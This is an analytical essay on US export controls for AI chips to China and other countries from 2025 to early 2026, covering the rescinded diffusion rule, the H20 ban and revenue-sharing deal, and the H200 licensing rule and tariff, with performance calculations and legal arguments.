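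BIS originally announced that using Ascend chips anywhere would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. By May 16, BIS had published an updated version that mentions only "the risks" of using them. Even the milder wording gave governments tired of American conditions a reason to hesitate before turning to Huawei.

Under the second BIS document, a seller might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model would serve military intelligence or help to make weapons of mass destruction. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not protect itself by declining to ask. But ordinary commercial rental remained legal, so a Chinese shopping company could still train its models on H100s in Malaysia. Wiley's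 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legality of such rental to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that renting out computing power is not an export.

The third document listed eleven warning signs of diversion and the checks that sellers should make on new customers. The difference from the diffusion rule is clearest here. Under the rule, BIS would have counted the chips going to each country, and trusted operators would have reported where the chips were. The guidance relied largely on sellers to notice problems, even though a seller loses a customer each time it finds one.

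### The Gulf agreements

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement and went on to the Emirates that week. Nvidia announced a first sale of 18,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, and the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, up to 500,000 chips a year were under discussion for the Emirates.

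Even at the TPP of a B200, Humain's 18,000 chips would have used more than four-fifths of Saudi Arabia's basic three-year quota. The diffusion rule could still have allowed sales on this scale, since G42 or Humain could have sought national status and American cloud companies could have built there under their own status. But all of these companies would have had to meet published conditions first. Without the rule, the administration could settle the terms with each government in private.

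That gave Trump something to trade and suited his aim of spreading American technology, but it also made the safeguards harder for outsiders to judge. Steptoe saw opportunities for AI growth in such deals, but warned in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* that a patchwork of arrangements could make it easier to divert chips to China.

### Was the rule worth keeping?

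Oracle, which rents out data centres around the world, called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Nvidia also lobbied hard against it. Both companies stood to lose sales, but they argued that most of the world would reject American quotas and paperwork and buy from Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent instead. In the week before the rule was withdrawn, Lisa Su, the head of chip designer AMD, asked senators for simple rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that the aim should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though with some guardrails.

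The rule also had critics outside the chip industry. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described how simple restrictions on China and a few other countries had become a "sweeping, interventionist framework" governing how many chips a country could have, where they could go and how their owners had to guard them. The Carnegie Endowment considered much of the concept sound, but worried that the rule was so complex that BIS would struggle to run it without long delays. It also expected some governments to see the quotas as a way of entrenching American companies.

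Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the rule's most prominent supporter in the industry. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS two weeks before the withdrawal, the company asked the administration to keep the rule in force while revising it, arguing that Chinese buyers would use any pause to stockpile chips through third countries. The rule let buyers order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without BIS review, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered. Thirty shell companies each ordering that many chips would get more than a whole country's quota.

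The evidence of smuggling in Anthropic's comment is uneven. The company cites a large and relevant case in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged that local firms had arranged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. It also cites 53,000 banned chips that reached China through South Korea, but these were worth only $12 million, or about $230 each. An H100 costs about a hundred times as much, so these were almost certainly not top AI chips.

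Anthropic also argued that there were not enough chips and electrical equipment to build large data centres in America and abroad at the same time, so each chip sold overseas might mean one fewer for an American developer. Anthropic's interest was as direct as Nvidia's opposing one, because it needed a great many chips itself and would have benefited from a rule that kept them in America.

The rule's supporters had the stronger argument about Huawei in 2025. Carnegie Endowment found no sign that Huawei had built a data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still importing and smuggling American ones. A Polish or Indian buyer who rejected Washington's terms would have had trouble finding a Chinese seller with chips to spare. The critics' case is stronger over five or ten years, because Chinese output will grow and a government that resents its quota has a reason to help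 a rival supplier. The complaint about second-tier status was also fair, and Anthropic partly conceded it by proposing that countries with good security be allowed to move up. BIS could have moved Poland and India up a tier and kept the reporting, but it dropped both the tiers and the reporting.

### A rule in force that nobody enforced

Kessler's instruction did not repeal the rule. From May 15, 2025, federal regulations required a licence to send an H100 to almost any country, but the agency in charge of them had promised not to enforce that requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a subsequent "lack of clarity" about which parts of the rule were still valid.

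The diffusion rule was hard to disregard cleanly because BIS had used it to merge the earlier country-by-country licence requirements for top chips, including the one for China, into a worldwide requirement. Taken literally, a promise to disregard that worldwide requirement left no general licence requirement for sending an H100 to China, but BIS kept requiring licences for exports there.

The rules were less clear for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which the 2023 rule had also covered. The diffusion rule kept a separate provision for them only for weaker chips, presumably because its worldwide licence requirement already covered the stronger ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller could argue that it needed no licence to send Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that such sales needed a licence.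 Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy without one for 18 months, and that Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. Any gap would have been shorter than that, since BIS had stopped enforcing the rule only a little over a year before its confirmation.

On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of the diffusion rule's text, including the country quotas and classification 4E091, the first American control on model weights, which it had never enforced. The new rule that did this also imposed licence requirements on five more countries. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, and an exemption that lets private manufacturers abroad receive chips while they develop, make or store them for permitted customers.

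## The H20 ban and its reversal, April to September 2025

In April 2025, a month before it abandoned the diffusion rule, the Trump administration tightened the controls on China by requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August it asked Nvidia for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

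### The April licence requirement

The government's April 9 letter to Nvidia covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two, according to the company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*. The H20 still fell below BIS's published limits on TPP and performance density, which BIS did not change. The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

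Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, so it could not easily sell its stock elsewhere. When it disclosed the letter on April 15, it expected a charge of $5.5 billion. In its quarterly results in May, NVIDIA (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion. Before the letter arrived, the company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue for the period. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The government imposed the same requirement on AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

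*The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress shortly before Nvidia disclosed the letter, cites a news report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. The think tank argued that BIS could already block these orders under a rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 performs 74 trillion a second in a shortened 32-bit format, so about 2,700 of them reach the limit, and the three buyers would have had to split their order across nearly 500 separate clusters to comply. At the chip's full 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, the limit is about 4,500 chips and the buyers would have needed about 290 clusters, which is hardly more plausible.

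The evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule was weaker. The Institute for Progress calculated that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model on 2,700 H20s would have taken at least four months, and thought the company had probably used more chips. But the Tencent instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training.

### Why a slow chip mattered

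The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it can write an answer for a single user faster because memory bandwidth sets the limit. For a model with 70 billion weights, which fills 70 gigabytes, that limit is about 57 tokens a second on the H20 (4,000 gigabytes a second ÷ 70) and 48 on the H100 (3,350 ÷ 70). This calculated lead of 19 percent is close to the 20 percent that ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives for small batches, in which the chip handles few requests together. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens, so serving one user leaves about 97 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle.

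Commercial services usually process many requests together, so each reading of the model's weights serves every user. Total output then rises with the number of users until the chip reaches its maximum arithmetic speed. The H20 reaches that point at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295.

| Users served at once | H20, total tokens a second | H100, total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
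| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 |

On these figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users. An operator with enough traffic to fill large batches would much prefer H100s, while the H20 suits services that need quick replies for fewer users per chip.

The calculation also leaves out the time needed to process the prompt. A model can process all the words of a prompt at once, so the speed of this step depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A 2,000-token prompt would take the H20 about a second and the H100 about a seventh of a second. In tests on a smaller model described by BestHub, a technical website and not a strong source, the H20 took longer than the H100 to produce its first token but then generated text faster, and was about 1.1 times as fast overall.

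The H20 also has more memory. With the 70-gigabyte model loaded, it has 26 gigabytes left for users' requests, while the H100 has 10. Operators can get round the shortage by splitting a model across several chips, which requires fast links between them, and the H20's links are as fast as the H100's. No chip reaches its theoretical bandwidth in practice, so real speeds are lower for both.

Inference had also become part of building models. Developers use it to generate training data from existing models. They also use it in reinforcement learning to produce a model's attempts at many problems, and the model then learns from the successful ones. The Institute for Progress therefore argued that H20s would help Chinese companies develop better models as well as run them.

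The 1.3 million H20s in the Chinese orders equal about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 1.6 million in memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress called the order more than six times the size of xAI's Colossus cluster. That is true of the number of chips, but the two were about equal for arithmetic-heavy training.

### Chips for magnets

On June 11 Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the administration meant to give China more access to advanced chips in return for rare earths. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," Bessent replied. He said the administration had done the opposite by restricting the H20, "a very upper-end chip". But two days earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025), a senior official had said the United States was willing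 to lift controls on certain chips if China approved mineral exports.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on July 10. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that H20 licences would be granted. On July 15 Bessent said the April restriction had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where American and Chinese officials had held trade talks in May and June (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025). Sacks also described the sales as part of the trade negotiation. Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (The Sun, *Nvidia’s AI chip resumption to China tied to rare earths talks*).

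In April, China had responded to Trump's tariffs by putting export controls on seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, says that slow Chinese licensing then threatened production lines around the world. Washington looked for bargaining leverage and found it in chip-design software as well as chips. It restricted exports of the software to China, then lifted the restrictions by early July.

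Officials probably did not plan the H20 ban as a bargaining tool, although the letter went out on the day Trump raised tariffs on China to 125 percent and BIS never followed it with a published rule. The government told Nvidia that the ban was about supercomputers and would last indefinitely, and Bessent gave the Senate no hint of a trade. Rhodium Group says that officials first described the ban as a bargaining chip in July. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick that the administration had misled the public either in April or in July.

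By July, officials valued access to magnets more than keeping the H20 from China, whatever they had intended in April. They could still have believed that AI will decide national power, since a magnet shortage does its damage much sooner. But their choice is hard to reconcile with treating the compute lead as a goal that overrides others, and it gave Beijing a reason to try the same pressure again. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines if Washington would trade its restrictions away.

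Bessent gave another reason on July 15, saying that Huawei and other Chinese firms already had "an equivalent chip". This weakens the bargaining explanation, because Beijing would gain little from a concession on a chip that its own companies could supply. Bessent's claim was also doubtful. Under BIS regulations, foreign availability requires comparable quality and sufficient quantity. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's best chip, the 910C, had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, told Lutnick in a letter that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

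Days after defending the H20 sales, Sacks signed the AI Action Plan, which called for denying adversaries advanced compute and tightening enforcement.

### Fifteen percent for the government

According to the Tax Policy Center, the Commerce Department did not approve the licences until August 8, two days after Trump and Huang agreed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) quotes him as saying he told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something". Trump also called the H20 "obsolete". Some BIS lawyers learned of the agreement from the press.

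Nvidia had sold or was ready to ship $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban, and a 15 percent share of that would have been about $1.1 billion.

Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025) reports that Bessent was asked whether the government was putting a price on national security. He said there were "no national security concerns here" because the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". Two months earlier, he had told senators that the H20 was a very high-end chip. He called the agreement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries.

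Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, replied that if the sales were dangerous, the government should prohibit them, since a payment would not make them safer. Peter Harrell, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, objected that even if the chips were harmless, an agency that brings in money by approving licences has a reason to approve more.

The agreement was also legally doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could argue that Nvidia made a separate, voluntary promise, and a BIS official has said that the payment does not appear in the licences. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that Trump's own words link the payment to the licences. Dong works for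 a legal advocacy group and wants someone to sue, but Trump's account is strong evidence of that link.

The Constitution is another obstacle, because it forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied this clause strictly, and in 1998 it struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports that Congress had labelled a user fee. The clause might not cover the H20, because TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and chips shipped directly from there to China are not exported from an American state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that this weakens the constitutional case but notes that the ban on licence fees would still apply. Dong argues more broadly that under the Constitution only Congress can levy taxes, and that a share of sales revenue is a tax because it is unrelated to what BIS spends on processing a licence.

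The ban on licence fees looks like the firmest ground for a challenge, because it applies wherever the chips ship from. Finding a plaintiff is harder. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, and they are better off keeping 85 percent of the revenue than making no sales. The Export Control Reform Act also shields BIS from most lawsuits, so a plaintiff would have to show that the agency had broken a clear prohibition. Dong thinks that rival chipmakers, American AI companies and even some states could sue, and that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers arguably have the most straightforward claim to have been harmed. On September 11 three Democratic members of Congress, Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), asked Trump to reverse the arrangement, citing the Constitution and the ban on fees.

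### The dependence argument

Officials also defended the sales as a way to hold China back. Most Chinese AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to move to CANN, Huawei's newer alternative. Officials argued that these developers would put off the move if they could buy a good enough Nvidia chip. Huawei would then lose sales, the research money from those sales, and the developers who would have found the faults in its software. A weaker business at home would also make it less able to compete abroad. American developers would stay ahead because the United States would sell China only older chips.

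Lutnick stressed software and the need to stay a step ahead of what China could build. According to Quartz, he also said China was "more than capable" of building its own chips. Sacks talked more about taking market share from Huawei. Bessent feared that if other countries replaced American chips with Chinese ones, the result would be a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

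Huang had made a similar case for years. He said in May that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). He had a commercial interest in ending the controls, but a loss that large suggests they gave Chinese suppliers an opening. Rhodium Group doubted that the policy would work but still expected Nvidia to find H20 buyers easily in the near term, because CUDA was much easier to use than CANN.

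### What would have to be true

Huawei was probably short of chips in 2025, not customers, so H20 sales were unlikely to hurt it quickly. Rhodium Group reports an internal US government estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while other estimates were 700,000 or more because Huawei had obtained processors from TSMC through intermediaries. Even 700,000 is only about half the number of H20s that three Chinese companies had on order. Most H20s would therefore have added to China's total compute rather than replaced Huawei chips. Sales might still slow Huawei later by keeping developers on Nvidia's CUDA software, but China would get the extra compute before the United States saw any such benefit.

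The argument also assumes that Huawei will have less money for research if it loses sales, but Beijing can subsidise the company. Beijing can't make up for a shortage of chipmaking equipment as easily, so the plan depends on keeping that equipment out of China. Rhodium Group expected the administration to keep it out, though the bargaining over the H20 made that less certain.

Chinese developers also had to trust their American supplier, and the April ban had just shown them that Washington could cut off the H20 by letter, without a published rule. Rhodium Group adds that a "sliding scale", under which the United States sells better chips as Chinese ones improve, gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei. The policy is meant to discourage Chinese chipmaking, but each Huawei advance would give China a better domestic chip and also push Washington to release a stronger Nvidia model.

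Software lock-in may not last either. Huawei was reportedly working on a translation layer to run CUDA-based models on Ascend chips. Its phone software similarly ran Android apps until Huawei had built up enough of its own. Doing the same for AI chips is technically much harder, but the Chinese government and many developers want it to succeed.

Finally, the chip has to be good enough to keep customers from switching but too weak to help China much. Lutnick's description of the H20 as "fourth best" is accurate for arithmetic speed, but the chip ranks third in memory bandwidth. China's plans to use AI across its factories and services require a great deal of inference, so the H20 could help where China's shortage was most immediate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published a letter from security specialists who called the chip "a potent accelerator" of China's frontier AI.

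Nvidia sometimes made claims that undercut the dependence argument. "H20 export controls didn't slow China," the company wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*. The ban had lasted about three months, too short a time to tell whether this was true. In Beijing, Huang said there was "no stopping the pace of domestic innovation" in China. If so, selling H20s would not stop it either, and the sales would have to be justified by American revenue and market share.

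### Beijing discourages purchases

On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20. In a statement carried by TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. It also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that Nvidia denied its chips had any backdoors. Eight days earlier, the White House's Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. The proposal was aimed at smuggling, but it also gave Beijing a plausible reason to distrust chips that Chinese companies bought legally.

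In the following days, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and security work. The notices did not ban the chip. Energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already technically barred new H20 installations, but Beijing had not been enforcing them strictly.

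Lutnick's televised remark about getting developers "addicted" may have made matters worse. Some senior Chinese leaders found it insulting, and it strengthened the push against the H20, according to a Financial Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*.

The security complaint could have been sincere, a way to protect Huawei, a way to press for better chips, or a mixture. Bessent took the notices as a sign that Beijing was "worried about the Nvidia chips becoming the standard in China". If he was right, Chinese officials also saw dependence as a real danger and were acting to prevent it. The American plan could work only if they left the choice to companies, which had been eager to buy.

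By late August a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but the company had reported no H20 revenue from China since the ban, according to Fortune (2025). This is weak evidence about demand, because Nvidia's latest quarter had ended in July, before most of the licensing. The US government had not yet put the 15 percent payment into a regulation. In December, after Trump had approved sales of the H200, Sacks said that taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation". He told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), that China was refusing the chips because it wanted to "prop up and subsidize Huawei".

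## The H200 decision, October 2025 to January 2026

While Beijing was steering Chinese companies away from the H20, Nvidia was asking Washington for permission to sell them a much faster chip. It first proposed the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, which Trump refused in the autumn of 2025. On December 8 he approved the H200 instead, and in January 2026 BIS wrote that decision into its regulations.

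### Half a Blackwell

Trump had floated the idea on August 11, when he said he might let China have a Blackwell if Nvidia would "take 30% to 50% off of it". The B30A roughly fitted that description. It would reportedly have had one processor die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic) and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, half as many of each as Nvidia's flagship B300. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts the B30A's TPP at about 30,000, more than twelve times the H20's, and its price at about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for a B300.

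Two B30As would have given a Chinese buyer the performance of one B300 for slightly less money. But using twice as many chips requires more servers and links, so the Institute for Progress estimated that a B30A training cluster would cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s.

Supporters of selling the B30A repeated the dependence argument. By October Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20, and a stronger chip looked like a way to win back customers who would otherwise go to Huawei. The Institute for Progress thought the ban might be a bargaining move to get the B30A. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, a round-up of the debate, quotes Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who wrote that selling modified Blackwells would "unilaterally surrender our greatest AI advantage".

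Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in South Korea on October 30. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes the outcome as a "freeze-for-freeze" agreement, and the US did not concede sales of the B30A as part of it. Khan and colleagues quote Trump as saying "we will not let anybody have" the most advanced chips "other than the United States". He can't have meant that literally, because his administration was planning to sell 35,000 Blackwell chips to the United Arab Emirates.

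### Trump approves the H200

Trump announced on social media on December 8 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that AMD and Intel would get similar terms. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, stayed off limits. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively" and that "$25%" would go to the United States. A White House official confirmed that Trump meant 25 percent, up from the 15 percent agreed for the H20, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell.

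Nvidia replied that the decision would "strike a thoughtful balance" between economic and security priorities (Fortune, 2025). Some officials saw the H200 as a compromise after Nvidia pushed for a Blackwell chip, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Huang had told reporters the week before that he did not know whether China would accept the H200.

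Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) gives the fullest account of the official reasoning, based on one anonymous person. According to that person, officials considered every option from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei. Trump chose the H200 after concluding that the security risk was fairly low, because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. In a letter questioning the decision, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted the reporting that officials had judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The letter also quoted their expectation that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

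Officials added that American buyers would stay about 18 months ahead. That figure compares the age of the best chip each side can buy. It doesn't account for the number of chips each side has, the main point in dispute over the following weeks.

### What the H200 adds

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) points out that the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, the chip Trump had just refused to allow. The B30A has nearly twice the TPP, but only because its TPP counts arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot do. On 8-bit numbers, the shortest that leading developers were then known to use for large-scale training, half a B300 (equivalent to a B30A) performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion. The larger difference was price. The H200 was more expensive, at $40,000 to $55,000 in May 2025.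 By selling the H200 and withholding the B30A, Washington mostly made Chinese developers pay more for similar performance.

Compared with the H20, the H200 was a very large step up for training. Take a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the scale of 2023's largest models, on chips that sustain 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run needs

H20: 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (148 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 1.95 million chip-days

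H200: 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

Ten thousand H20s would take 195 days to complete the same training run that ten thousand H200s would complete in 29. The Council on Foreign Relations says that the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a 2025-scale run would be about 18 times as large. A cluster of 100,000 H200s could finish it in about 52 days, while 100,000 H20s would need nearly a year, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

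It takes about 67,000 H20s to match 10,000 H200s for training. The H20s would cost $800 million at $12,000 each, while the H200s would cost $400 million to $550 million, or a third to a half less.

How far an H200 owner would still trail a Blackwell owner is harder to say. Nvidia advertised Blackwell as 30 times as fast at inference. Khan and colleagues divide that figure by 2, because Nvidia had run the Blackwell on 4-bit numbers and the H200 on 8-bit ones. They divide it by 3.5 because Nvidia had compared a tightly linked group of 72 Blackwells with H200s linked in groups of eight, and by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper:

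30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7

The networking step is the weak one because it assumes that Chinese engineers could link H200s in much larger groups, using a capability that Nvidia once advertised but no longer seems to sell. Industry experts told Khan and colleagues that without this capability, Blackwell would have a 2.5-fold to fivefold cost advantage over the H200 in running a typical large model.

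For training, Khan and colleagues put the extra cost of an H200 cluster at about 50 percent. Their figures for eight-chip servers show where this comes from. At equal 8-bit speed, H200 servers cost about 23 percent more than B300 servers, need 2.25 times as much networking and use 52 percent more energy. Servers make up 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so

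0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

A company with a strong reason to train a model would pay that, and Beijing could subsidise the difference. Chips of the H200's generation were not obsolete, although American developers were replacing them. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on them.

### Which chips the January rule covers

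BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* gives these limits as alternatives, but the regulation joins them with "and".

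BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review | Inside the 25% tariff's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
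| B30A (reported) | about 30,000 | 4,000 | No | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

AMD's MI325X is less than half a percent under the TPP limit. A limit of 16,000 would have been enough for the H200, so BIS evidently chose the higher number to allow the MI325X as well. BIS also required chips to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which stops Nvidia from designing a new one just below the limits, as it had done with the H20.

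The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries, for buyers in Russia and Iran, and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, said the last restriction keeps Chinese cloud companies from using American chips to compete overseas, but also means that every H200 they buy goes to China.

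### Conditions on the sales

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to certify several things:

- **Volume.** Exports of the chip to China and Macau will come to no more than half of what American customers have received for use in the United States.
- **American supply.** The sales will not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or take factory capacity from chips meant for Americans.
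- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will check a sample from every shipment on American soil.
- **Customers.** The buyer screens its own customers and has physical security, and the exporter gives BIS a list of any Chinese or other listed foreign users who will rent the chips remotely.
- **Military use.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and barred parties will not get remote access to them.

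In the rule's introduction, BIS describes the volume cap as a share of units shipped. The regulation defines it as a share of total TPP, counted from when the chip first went on sale to American customers. For a single model the limit is the same either way, since every H200 has the same TPP. Counting from launch matters more, because two years of American purchases immediately raise the number of chips China can buy. McGuire puts American H200 purchases at about 2 million, which would allow 1 million for China, and thinks the H100 might add another million under its own cap. CNAS (2026) estimated almost 900,000 H200s.

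The cap on China's purchases of a chip rises with American purchases of the same model, regardless of how much compute China already has. This hardly mattered for the H200, since American customers were moving to Blackwell, but McGuire was concerned about the precedent. He calculated that if BIS applied the same formula to Blackwell a year later, China could buy 2.5 million GB300s.

The condition on American supply is potentially the strictest. H200s and Blackwells use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, which was scarce, so almost any large Chinese order might delay an American one, and the condition could block most sales if read strictly. But BIS allows for "normal lead times" without defining them, and McGuire doubted that the Commerce Department could ever prove that a certification was knowingly false.

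The laboratory can establish that a chip is an H200 and runs no faster than its maker claims, but to know where the chip will be in a year, BIS depends mostly on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. McGuire expected the main customers to be companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which have documented relationships with China's military or security services. The US Defense Department lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that nobody could feasibly control who uses the chips or for what purpose.

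In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. BIS could still refuse any application, and it expected only about 100 additional applications a year. Kessler later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

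### Collecting the 25 percent

The testing requirement also let the government collect the payment as an import tax. H200s shipped directly from Taiwan to China would not pass through American customs, but those that stop in the United States for testing count as imports.

Trump imposed that tax on January 14, in the proclamation published as Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, under which a president can restrict imports that threaten national security. The 25 percent duty applies to chips in two narrow bands, which White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* sets out:

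- A TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls in this band.
- A TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The MI325X falls in this one.

Chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, consumer products, industry and government are exempt from the duty. Importers can usually claim a refund, called drawback, on goods they re-export, but Trump ruled that out. An H200 declared at $40,000 therefore incurs a duty of $10,000 if it is bound for Shanghai, but none if it is bound for a data centre in Texas. The H100 lies outside both bands, so Nvidia would owe nothing on it. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, this suggests that the government meant to approve only the H200 and the MI325X.

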